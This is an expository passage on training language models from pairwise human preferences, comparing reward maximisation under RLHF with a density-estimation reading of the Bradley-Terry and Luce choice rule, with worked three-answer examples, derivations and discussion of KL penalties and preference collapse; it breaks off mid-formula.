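# Density estimation versus reinforcement learning for learning from pairwise human preferences

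## Background: learning from choices between two answers

Learning from pairwise preferences trains a language model on people's choices. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer, and training then shifts the model towards the sort of answer that annotators pick. Developers turned to this method because people can often recognise a good answer even when they can't write down what makes it good. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and for a time it was the focus of much of the interest in training models after their first pass over raw text. It is now one part of that later training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised September 2026) lists it alongside an earlier stage in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the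 result.

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a function that scores answers, so that differences in score predict which of two answers an annotator picks. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) interprets the first step differently. It supposes that an annotator has an implicit probability distribution over answers, and that this distribution generates the annotator's choices. Fitting the reward model then amounts to estimating the distribution, which statisticians call density estimation. The two interpretations share most of their mathematics but differ on what the score means, and therefore on how a developer should use it.

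### A language model as a distribution over whole answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.18. So for any one prompt, the model is a probability distribution over all the answers it could give. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, written π. We write x for an answer and hold the prompt fixed, a simplification that Dumoulin and colleagues also make.

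In a simple example, a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The model before preference training, called the reference model or π_ref, produces them with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The annotator's implicit preference distribution, p*, is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the annotator's favourite is A, the answer the reference model gives least often.

If someone could draw answers from p* directly, estimating it would be routine. A thousand draws would contain around 600 As, 300 Bs and 100 Cs, and the observed frequencies would be the maximum-likelihood estimate, the distribution under which that sample is most probable. Real tasks have too many possible answers for counting to work, so researchers instead adjust a network's parameters to maximize the average of log π(x) over the sample. Pretraining does this with human text, token by token. The same network is called a probability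 model during pretraining and a policy afterwards, and Dumoulin and colleagues wonder whether this change of vocabulary leads researchers to overlook useful statistical tools.

### Comparisons instead of samples

Preference data contain no samples from p*. Each record consists of a prompt, two answers and a choice between them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which the reference model generates both answers and a human labeller marks the one they prefer. The answers in the data therefore depend on what the model tends to generate, and only the choices carry information about the annotator.

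In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper whose pipeline later systems followed, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found two reasons to collect choices rather than scores. People struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores. Their labellers picked the best of four answers rather than two, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. Five thousand such choices were enough to teach a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a requested style, and human judges preferred its text to that of the untuned model 86% of the time.

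The choices were noisy. On four-way comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on one of the summarisation tasks. These figures don't show whether individual people were inconsistent or had stable preferences that differed from each other's. In either case, a model of the choices has to be probabilistic.

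### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward-model loss

The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from a paper of 1952, though the logician Ernst Zermelo had already described it in 1929 for ranking chess players. It gives every answer a score r and sets

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives a probability of 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

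The same formula is called the Luce choice rule when it is written with positive weights instead of scores. The annotator picks A over B with probability p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B)). If the annotator in the example follows this rule, the three possible comparisons have the following probabilities.

| Comparison | Calculation | Probability that the first wins | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
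| A against B | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.667 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| A against C | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.857 | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 |
| B against C | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.75 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |

If we set C's reward to 0, B's reward is ln 3 and A's is ln 6. The zero point is arbitrary because adding the same number to all three rewards changes no choice probability. Rafailov and colleagues show that this also leaves the best policy in the reinforcement learning step unchanged.

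In practice nobody knows the rewards, and a network has to learn them. For each record, with x_w for the winner and x_l for the loser, the loss is

−log σ(r(x_w) − r(x_l)),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. This is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier whose task is to predict the winner, and it is also maximum likelihood, applied to choices instead of answers.

As long as the annotator sometimes picks the less favoured answer, this loss is lowest at a finite gap between the two rewards, the one that reproduces the annotator's actual frequencies. For example, C wins against A one time in seven, so the best gap is ln 6, where the average loss is 0.41. The average loss is 0.69 when both answers have the same reward. At a gap of 4 it is 0.59, because each occasional win for C then adds a large loss.

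This limit on the fitted rewards disappears when an annotator's choices are perfectly consistent. Ziegler and colleagues tested such a case by replacing the human with a classifier of product reviews, which always picked the continuation it scored as most positive. With between 20,000 and 60,000 of these simulated choices, they raised the classifier's score nearly as far as they could by training on the score directly. The experiment is good evidence that comparisons can be used to steer a model. We can learn little from it about the size of the fitted rewards, because perfectly consistent choices determine only the order of the answers, not the gaps between their rewards.

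### The reinforcement learning step

With a reward model in hand, the second step looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of answers drawn from the policy. The second, the KL penalty, charges the policy for moving away from the reference model, at a price that the positive number β sets. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions,

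KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x)),

which is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric: KL(p* ‖ π_ref) in the example is 0.50, and KL(π_ref ‖ p*) is 0.58.

Without the penalty, the best policy in the example gives A every time. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy varied and partly to keep it near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In their story-writing tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent, since labellers judged only the style. They found that the further they let the policy move from π_ref, the higher its reward and the less natural its writing. To optimise the policy, they subtracted β log(π(x) / π_ref(x)) from the reward of each sampled answer and applied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small.

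The objective also has an exact solution, which a few lines of algebra deliver. Put both terms into one sum over answers:

J(π) = Σ π(x) [r(x) − β log(π(x) / π_ref(x))].

Because r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / [π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z = Σ π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) be its actual sum, and define

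π_β(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Substituting this gives

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π_β) + β log Z.

Only the first term depends on π. It is at most zero, and it equals zero only when π = π_β. So the unique best policy is π_β, which is proportional to π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β).

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the same rewriting. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, points out that the result follows from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, without calculus or convexity theory. The sum Z must be finite, which it always is for a finite set of answers. The formula is much older than its use here. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language model researchers, according to Dymetman, largely rediscovered it.

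The formula multiplies the reference model's odds between any two answers by the exponential of their difference in reward divided by β. In the reference model, the odds of A against C are 2 to 5. At β = 1 the optimum multiplies these odds by 6, which makes them 12 to 5 in favour of A. At β = 2 the factor is only the square root of 6, so the odds are almost even.

The formula is impractical to use directly with a real language model, because Z is a sum over every answer the model could write, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning approaches π_β by sampling answers and adjusting the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fits the policy to the comparisons with a classification loss.

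### Forward and reverse KL

The last line of the derivation shows that maximising the KL-penalised reward in RLHF brings the policy closer to a target distribution, π_β. The distance being minimised is the KL divergence with the policy as its first argument. The order of the arguments matters whenever one distribution is fitted to another.

For a target p and a policy π, the forward KL divergence, KL(p ‖ π), is an average over answers drawn from the target. It becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything the target can produce, so minimising it makes the policy cover the whole target. The reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ p), is an average over the policy's own answers. An answer the policy never gives adds nothing to this average, so a policy that cannot match the target exactly may settle on one of the target's peaks and give little probability to the others.

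*TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, overstates the second point when it holds that a policy can collapse to a single peak without penalty under reverse KL. A policy that always answers A is still penalized, with a reverse KL of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, from p*, whereas its forward KL is infinite. Both divergences are zero when the policy equals the target, and *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) allows that very expressive models may reduce the difference between them, though it still expects the two to perform differently in practice.

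The choice between forward and reverse KL usually depends on the available data. Maximum likelihood on ordinary samples minimises forward KL, which is practical in pretraining because human text supplies the samples. Once preference training begins, the target distribution is hard to sample from. Reverse KL requires only samples from the policy and a score for each. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that this is why reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs normally uses reverse KL.

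### A goal to maximise or a distribution to reproduce

Exponentiating the three rewards in the example, ln 6, ln 3 and 0, gives 6, 3 and 1, the proportions of p*. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that this holds generally for annotators who follow the Luce choice rule. A developer can therefore interpret the rewards as measures of how good each answer is, in which case the model should maximize reward by always answering A. The developer can also interpret them as the logarithm of a distribution the model should have, in which case it should answer A six times in ten, B three times and C once.

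Rafailov and colleagues give an example that favours the first course. A model should learn about a misconception that half of all people believe, but it should not assert the misconception in half of its replies. Their example concerns models that imitate human text, but the same problem arises when models imitate preferences. If C is a factual error, it is not desirable for a model to give it a tenth of the time.

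*Beyond RLHF* (2025) takes the opposing view. It formulates the problem in terms of comparisons and a desired model, without a reward. Maximising a reward therefore needs a justification, which the paper argues existing theory assumes instead of supplying. The paper also identifies a dilemma in choosing the penalty weight β. If the penalty compensates for scarce data, β should shrink as the data grow. But as β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, which is undesirable in a language model. If β stays above zero, the penalty continues to limit what the policy can learn from the data.

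The strength of this objection depends on whether the choices encode a distribution worth having. A ratio of 6 to 3 between A and B looks like variety that a model should keep if they are two good opening lines for a story, but like annotators' mistakes if they are a right and a wrong answer to a sum. The comparison data could be identical in both cases, so a developer who picks one reading over the other relies on an assumption about the annotators.

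## What a reward model estimates: the implicit preference distribution

Dumoulin and colleagues rely on the Luce choice rule to interpret reward modelling as density estimation. Under this rule, an annotator picks x_A over x_B with probability p*(x_A) / (p*(x_A) + p*(x_B)), where p* is the implicit preference distribution. Nobody observes p*, and the annotator need not be able to describe it.

### Where the choice rule comes from

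The rule comes from mathematical psychology. Roger Shepard used the same ratio in 1957 to model how responses learned for one stimulus carry over to similar ones. Two years later, R. Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of choosing one item over another stay the same regardless of what other options are available. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) singles out this axiom as a notable contribution to a field that had developed little since the late 1920s.

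Suppose the annotator from the earlier example sees A, B and C together and picks them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The odds of A against B are 2 to 1. By the axiom, they remain 2 to 1 when C is absent, so A beats B two times in three, as the Luce rule requires. p*(x) is therefore the probability that the annotator would pick x if every possible answer were available at once. For text, nobody can check this extrapolation directly, and it may be a poor one. *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin, 2010) reports that the rule fits choices between two stimuli well but does not seem to scale to larger sets.

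Luce's original characterisation needs data on every possible set of options. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* contrasts it with a second one, published by Luce and Patrick Suppes in 1965, which applies to choices between two options. It requires the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. The example meets this condition, since 2 × 3 = 6. If an annotator's odds were 2 for A over B and 3 for B over C, but only 4 for A over C, no p* would generate those choices under the Luce rule.

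### People as part of a sampler

Dumoulin and colleagues took the idea of an implicit distribution from experiments in which people help a computer to draw samples. Sanborn and Griffiths (2007), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, wanted to know which objects people associate with a category, such as the shapes they would call a giraffe. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a method for sampling from a distribution p when a program can only compare its values at two points. The program keeps a current object x, proposes a variation x′, and either moves to x′ or stays at x. Under one valid rule, the Barker acceptance rule, it moves with probability p(x′) / (p(x′) + p(x)). This is also the Luce choice rule, a model of how people choose between options, so Sanborn and Griffiths let a person make the decision.

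The chain visits objects in proportion to p because it moves between any two objects equally often in each direction. In the three-answer example, suppose each step proposes one of the other two answers at random. If the chain is at A 60% of the time and at B 30% of the time, moves from A to B make up 0.6 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.1 of all steps, and moves from B to A make up 0.3 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.1. The same holds for the other pairs, so once the chain visits the answers in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it keeps doing so.

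To test the method, Sanborn and Griffiths taught people a distribution and then tried to recover it. Participants learned to distinguish farmed fish, whose heights followed a bell curve, from ocean fish of all heights. They then repeatedly chose which of two fish came from the farm. The experimenters dropped ten of the fifty participants, eight of them because their chains had not converged. Among the other forty, the average height in the samples corresponded well to the average in training, but the samples tended to be more spread out than the training heights. Sanborn and Griffiths suggest that people may have misperceived the heights or chosen less consistently than the Luce rule predicts.

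More recent experiments replace the person with a model. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) has GPT-4 choose between colours, and *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) uses a vision-language model's choices in the same way.

The fish task had a right answer, which gave Sanborn and Griffiths a reason to expect people to follow the Luce rule. If one of two objects belongs to the category and nothing else distinguishes them, Bayes' rule gives a probability of p(x₁) / (p(x₁) + p(x₂)) that the first object is the one that belongs. A person who picks the first object with this probability follows the Luce rule. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it is right less often than always picking the more likely object.

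This argument doesn't apply to an annotator who picks the better of two answers, because the annotator isn't judging membership of a category. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) gives a derivation that does apply. A person assigns each option a utility, random noise shifts both utilities, and the person picks the option that comes out higher. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the choice probability is a logistic function of the difference in utility. When the utility is log p*(x) and the noise has a standard size, the result is the Luce rule. But the utility a listener assigns to a pleasant chord, which is the paper's example, or an annotator assigns to a good answer need not be the logarithm of any distribution that person has in mind. In that case p* is the exponential of the utility, rescaled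 to sum to one, and it takes a further argument to show that a language model should sample from it.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

The sampler produces draws from p* because each choice determines the next pair. Reward modelling instead uses pairs from a proposal distribution q, often obtained by sampling the reference model twice. By Theorem 1 of Dumoulin and colleagues, if the annotator follows the Luce rule and q gives every pair of answers a positive probability, the expected reward-model loss reaches its minimum when exp(r(x)) is proportional to p*(x).

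To prove this, take one pair. Let P* be the annotator's probability of picking x_A, and let P_r = σ(r(x_A) − r(x_B)) be the probability that the reward model predicts. The expected loss on the pair is

−P* log P_r − (1 − P*) log(1 − P_r) = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ P_r).

Here H(P*) is the entropy of the annotator's choice, a measure of how unpredictable that choice is. For A against C it is 0.41, which is why the loss on that pair could not fall below 0.41 in the earlier example. Because H(P*) does not depend on r, training can reduce only the KL term, averaged over the pairs drawn from q.

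This average is never negative, and setting r = log p* makes it zero. Any other reward function that minimises the loss must also bring it to zero. Since every pair has positive probability under q, the KL term must be zero for each pair separately, and that happens only when the two choice probabilities are equal:

σ(r(x_A) − r(x_B)) = σ(log p*(x_A) − log p*(x_B)).

The function σ is strictly increasing, so equal outputs mean equal inputs. Removing σ from both sides and rearranging gives

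r(x_A) − log p*(x_A) = r(x_B) − log p*(x_B).

The left side depends only on x_A and the right side only on x_B. If we hold x_B fixed and let x_A range over all answers, the left side cannot change. It is therefore a constant, C, and

r(x) = log p*(x) + C, or equivalently exp(r(x)) = e^C p*(x).

In the three-answer example, the rewards ln 6, ln 3 and 0 correspond to C = ln 10.

Dumoulin and colleagues derive the theorem from a lemma that they state for injective scores, meaning that no two answers have the same score. The proof never uses this condition, so the lemma holds without it. Many distributions of interest violate the condition, including the two-peaked one in their own simulation.

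### What the theorem needs

The theorem has four premises, and the fitted reward goes wrong in a different way when each one fails.

If the annotator does not follow the Luce rule, the loss still has a minimum, but there may be no p* to recover. Suppose A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. When annotators see all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every answer the same reward, so the normalised distribution is uniform even though the annotator has a clear preference in every comparison. If the pair C and A is rare under q, the fit ranks A above B and B above C. The estimate then depends on which pairs the developer collected, which cannot happen when the premises hold.

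The premise that every pair can occur is stronger than necessary when the set of answers is finite. It is enough that a chain of comparisons links every answer to every other. If annotators compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, the reward differences ln 2 and ln 3 still add up to ln 6, the difference between A and C. If no comparison involved C, its reward could be any number. A language model that assigns every token a positive probability formally satisfies the premise, but many answers will be so improbable that no annotator ever reads them.

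The reward model must also be flexible enough to represent log p*. A model that has to give A and B the same reward cannot do this. If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting gap between that shared reward and C's is about 1.41, which lies between the true gaps of 1.79 for A and 1.10 for B. Normalising gives A and B about 0.45 each and C about 0.11. The result again depends on q, since more comparisons of A with C would widen the gap.

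The last premise is unlimited data. If A and C are compared only ten times, there is about a one in five chance that A wins all ten, and the data then put no upper limit on how far A's reward can exceed C's. Even with unlimited data, gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the minimum, as Dumoulin and colleagues point out.

### A simulation with a known answer

Dumoulin and colleagues tested the theorem in a setting where they knew p*. The answers were numbers between −10 and 10. The simulated annotator's distribution had a narrow peak at −2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25 and 40% of the probability, and a wide peak at 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 60%. They drew 32,768 pairs of answers uniformly, generated the choices with the Luce rule, and trained a network with four hidden layers of 64 units on this data for 8,192 steps. The learned reward, once exponentiated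 and normalised, closely matched the annotator's distribution, including both peaks.

The experiment satisfies the theorem's premises almost by construction, so it tests whether ordinary training can find the minimum in an easy case. It doesn't test whether people follow the Luce rule. Dumoulin and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also uses a lot of data for a one-dimensional problem.

The Luce rule compares the heights of the distribution at two points, whereas the probability of a region depends on the heights added up across it. In the target distribution, more of the probability lies around 2.5 than around −2.5, but the narrow peak at −2.5 is higher, by a ratio of 8 to 3. An annotator choosing between exactly −2.5 and exactly 2.5 therefore picks −2.5 about 73% of the time.

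### Using the policy as its own reward model

Theorem 1 leaves the constant C undetermined, and turning the reward into a distribution requires the sum of exp(r(x)) over all answers, which for text is as impractical as the sum Z. Dumoulin and colleagues avoid it by defining the reward as the log-probability of the language model itself, r(x) = log π(x). The predicted choice probability becomes

σ(log π(x_A) − log π(x_B)) = π(x_A) / (π(x_A) + π(x_B)),

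and the loss for a record with winner x_w and loser x_l is −log[π(x_w) / (π(x_w) + π(x_l))]. There is no separate reward model to train, and no reinforcement learning step afterwards.

At the minimum, the theorem gives π(x) = e^C p*(x) for every answer x. Since π and p* each sum to one, summing both sides over all answers gives 1 = e^C, so C = 0 and π = p*. A language model's probabilities over answers sum to one automatically, because its next-token probabilities sum to one at every step.

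However, normalisation makes gaps in the data more harmful. Suppose annotators compare only A and B. The policies (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) both predict their choices perfectly, although the second produces C most of the time. Their loss is identical because it depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. With a separate reward model, the same gap would leave C with an arbitrary score, whereas here the trained model itself may produce an answer that no annotator has approved.

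### Why choices cannot fix the sharpness of p*

Even with every premise in place, recovering p* depends on how closely a person's choices track their preferences. The Luce rule fixes this in advance. A more flexible version, which Sanborn and Griffiths also consider, raises each probability to a positive power γ:

P(x_A chosen over x_B) = p*(x_A)^γ / (p*(x_A)^γ + p*(x_B)^γ).

At γ = 1 this is the Luce rule. As γ grows, the annotator picks the favoured answer more reliably, and as γ approaches zero, the probability of picking either answer approaches one half. Sanborn and colleagues introduced the exponent because motivated participants can choose more consistently than probability matching predicts.

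The choice probabilities depend on p* and γ only through p*^γ, so any change in γ can be cancelled by making p* more or less concentrated. All four rows of the following table produce the same choice probabilities as the original example.

| Assumed γ | p*(A) | p*(B) | p*(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.940 | 0.059 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 |

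More comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish between the rows, because all the rows assign the same probability to any given dataset. Statisticians call such a quantity not identifiable. Having people choose among many options wouldn't help either if the probability of choosing each option is still proportional to p*^γ. The data do determine the order of the answers, the position of any peaks, and the reward, which in this model equals γ log p*(x) plus a constant. A developer needs the exponent γ only to convert the reward into p*.

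Sanborn and Griffiths set the distribution in the fish experiment themselves, so they could look for the exponent's effect. For a bell curve, an exponent of γ multiplies the standard deviation of the samples by 1/√γ, so γ = 0.5 would make it 41% larger than that of p*. The extra spread they observed is equally consistent with an exponent below one and with errors in judging height, so the experiment did not determine γ.

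Without a known target, researchers have to assume a value, and different conventions give different answers. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, state that exact recovery of the distribution requires knowing both the type and level of noise in people's judgements. Their noise scale s corresponds to 1/γ. In their simulations they set it to about 0.78, which gives the noise a variance of one, whereas the ordinary Luce rule has s = 1. For the choices in the example, their convention gives (0.547, 0.318, 0.135) instead of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). This does no harm in their simulations because the simulated expert follows the same convention, but they warn that a wrong noise level distorts the estimated correction that turns the distribution of winning answers into the target.

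The type of noise is a little easier to check than its level. Mikkola and colleagues also analyse noise that follows an exponential distribution. Under that assumption, with the noise scale at one, the choices in the example imply gaps in log p* of 0.41 between A and B, 0.69 between B and C, and 1.25 between A and C. The first two gaps add up to only 1.10, so no single p* fits. Changing the noise level multiplies all three gaps by the same factor, so the contradiction remains. Comparisons can therefore provide evidence against a type of noise, but they give no information about γ once the type is fixed.

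A developer could set γ = 1 by definition and let p* describe how annotators choose, without claiming that a preference lies behind their choices. This makes p* identifiable, but it weakens the case for giving a language model the same distribution. In Harrison and colleagues' model, the noise includes errors of perception and thought as well as differences between people. Suppose an annotator's underlying preference over answers A, B and C is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and better pay or clearer instructions raise γ from 1 to 2. A developer who still assumes γ = 1 will estimate (0.783, 0.196, 0.022). The trained model would give answer C about a fifth as often as before, although nobody's opinion of C had changed.

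Harrison and colleagues deliberately changed the sharpness of the distribution. They asked participants to move a slider until a colour best matched a word such as "lavender", and in one version they averaged ten responses before continuing. Averaging reduces the noise, which corresponds to a higher γ, and other participants rated the resulting colours as better matches. The sharper distribution was more useful for finding good examples of lavender, but its sharpness came partly from the experimenters' decision to average.

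### What "density" means for text

Strictly, a density describes a continuous quantity such as height, but statisticians also use "density estimation" for discrete data. For text, p*(x) is the ordinary probability of one exact string of tokens. This matters because people's preferences are usually about what an answer says, while the Luce rule applies to particular strings.

Suppose the answer A can be worded in 1,000 equally good ways, while B and C have one wording each. If p* gives A a total probability of 0.6, each wording of A has a probability of 0.0006. C has a probability of 0.1, so the Luce rule predicts that an annotator would pick C over any given wording of A more than 99% of the time. If the annotator instead picks each wording of A over C six times in seven, as the original example suggests, each wording has six times the weight of C, and p* gives A a total probability of over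 99.9%. The fitted distribution therefore gives more total probability to answers that can be worded in more ways, even when the annotator's opinion of each answer stays the same.

Length causes a similar problem. Because token probabilities multiply, long strings usually have much lower probabilities than short ones. Dumoulin and colleagues used a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens as a simulated annotator's p*. The model generated long text, but under the Luce rule the simulated annotator picked sentences of 20 tokens or fewer over those of 30 or more about 97% of the time. They consider this unrealistic for a human annotator and propose a choice rule that corrects for length.

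The number of possible strings is a further difficulty. In the same experiments, Dumoulin and colleagues used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a maximum length of 50, which allows about 10^224 strings of that length. Almost all of them are gibberish. If, for illustration, 10^60 strings are sensible, their rewards must be about 377 points higher than those of the gibberish strings for them to make up half of p*. With a gap of only 20 points, an annotator would choose a gibberish string over a sensible one about once in 500 million comparisons, so nobody could distinguish a gap of 20 from one of 377 using a realistic dataset. Yet with a gap of 20, nearly every sample from p* would be gibberish. Comparisons can show which of two sensible answers an annotator prefers, but in practice a model has to learn to write sensible text from its earlier training.

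## Maximising the reward or matching the distribution

After fitting rewards to comparisons, a developer must still choose which policy to train towards. In the three-answer example, the reference model produces A, B and C with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the annotator's p* is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the rewards are ln 6, ln 3 and 0. Each objective below has a different best policy.

| Objective | A | B | C |
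|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the reward alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise the reward with a KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| The same, β = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| The same, β = 0.1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 | 0.00000004 |
| Match preferences | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Preference matching means the policy produces answers in the proportions of p*. The KL-penalised rows come from the formula for π_β. At β = 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by 6, 3 and 1 gives 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and dividing these by their sum, 2.6, gives the policy. At β = 0.5 the multipliers are squared, and at β = 0.1 they are raised to the tenth power. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the row for 0.1 is the closest to practice.

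No value of β produces p* exactly. β = 0.65 comes close, with (0.597, 0.308, 0.095), but only because this reference model ranks the answers in the reverse of the annotator's order, with similar spacing. If the reference model were (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), a β of about 0.39 would give A and B the correct ratio of 2 to 1, but C would have less than 1% instead of 10%.

### KL-penalised reinforcement learning also fits a distribution

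RLHF as developers practise it fits a distribution, as density estimation does. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue this in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, using the identity derived earlier, by which maximising the KL-penalised reward minimises the reverse KL divergence from the policy to π_β. This target differs from the one density estimation fits, and it stays fixed during training because it depends only on the reference model, the reward and β.

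Korbak and colleagues interpret π_β as a Bayesian posterior. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence about each answer, and training updates the prior to fit the evidence. In the example at β = 1, C keeps 19% of the probability, nearly twice its share in p*, because the prior favoured it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the proof as the same one that justifies variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a posterior that is too hard to compute.

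This view helps distinguish two ways training can fail. The developer may have chosen a bad target, or the algorithm may have approximated a good target poorly. The developer can also choose among algorithms. For example, to stop a model from swearing, a developer can discard every sample that contains a swear word and draw again. This samples from the desired posterior without further training.

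Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They point out that maximising reward without a KL term degrades a model, and that Generative Distributional Control, which is not reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of KL-penalised training by minimising a forward KL divergence. This is a good reason to credit the divergence with the success of KL-penalised training. But it doesn't show which distribution to aim for, and Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on settings such as β. In the table, changing β alone moves A from 0.46 to 0.9985.

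The target is no longer fixed if developers drop the KL penalty, as some do when a program can mark answers right or wrong. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the target is then the current policy restricted to its correct answers. If A and B were correct and C wrong, the first target would be (0.4, 0.6, 0), and ideal updates would keep A and B in a ratio of 2 to 3 indefinitely. But real updates use random samples, and each batch shifts the policy that determines the next target. For a simplified version of this process, Huang and colleagues prove that the noise lowers the policy's expected entropy, a measure of its variety, even when the average update is zero. The proof assumes that entropy is a concave function of the network's parameters along each update.

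### When the targets coincide

If the reference model gives every answer the same probability and β = 1, the KL-penalised optimum is proportional to exp(r(x)) and so equals p*. For any β, π_β equals p* only if the reference model is proportional to p* raised to the power 1 − 1/β. At β = 2, for instance, the reference model would have to be the square root of p*, rescaled to sum to one. A developer cannot build such a model without knowing p*, and a uniform distribution over strings of tokens would produce almost nothing but gibberish.

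Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus removes the reference model from the formula. The objective becomes

E_π[r(x)] + αH(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(x) log π(x).

For k possible answers, the KL divergence from a uniform distribution is log k − H(π), so the earlier derivation applies with a uniform reference and α in place of β. The optimum is proportional to exp(r(x)/α), or equivalently to p*(x)^(1/α). It matches p* at α = 1 and is (0.783, 0.196, 0.022) at α = 0.5. As α approaches zero, all the probability shifts to A.

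A bonus weight of 1 is correct only if the annotator follows the Luce rule exactly. If choices depend on p*^γ, recovering p* requires a weight of γ, which cannot be inferred from comparisons.

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate the two effects of the KL penalty. The divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is a cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the policy's answers are under the reference model, minus the policy's own entropy. Giving the entropy a weight α and the cross-entropy a weight β leads to an optimum proportional to

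π_ref(x)^(β/α) exp(r(x)/α).

The ordinary penalty has α = β, so lowering it to weaken the reference model's influence also makes the policy more concentrated. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy in the example is (0.587, 0.306, 0.107), which is close to p* but shifted slightly towards the reference model.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where 51% of labellers prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A reward model that represents this split perfectly gives the first answer a reward ln(51/49), or about 0.04, higher than the second. A policy that maximises reward alone gives the first answer every time, so the preference of the other 49% has no effect.

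This example has no KL penalty. If we add one, and the reference model gives both answers equally often, the first answer gets 51% of the probability at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. Larger majorities grow faster, and Slocum and colleagues calculate that an 80 to 20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% at β = 0.1.

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for a different effect, which can occur even at β = 1. For any two answers, the optimal policy has odds of

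π_β(x₁) / π_β(x₂) = [π_ref(x₁) / π_ref(x₂)] × [p*(x₁) / p*(x₂)]^(1/β).

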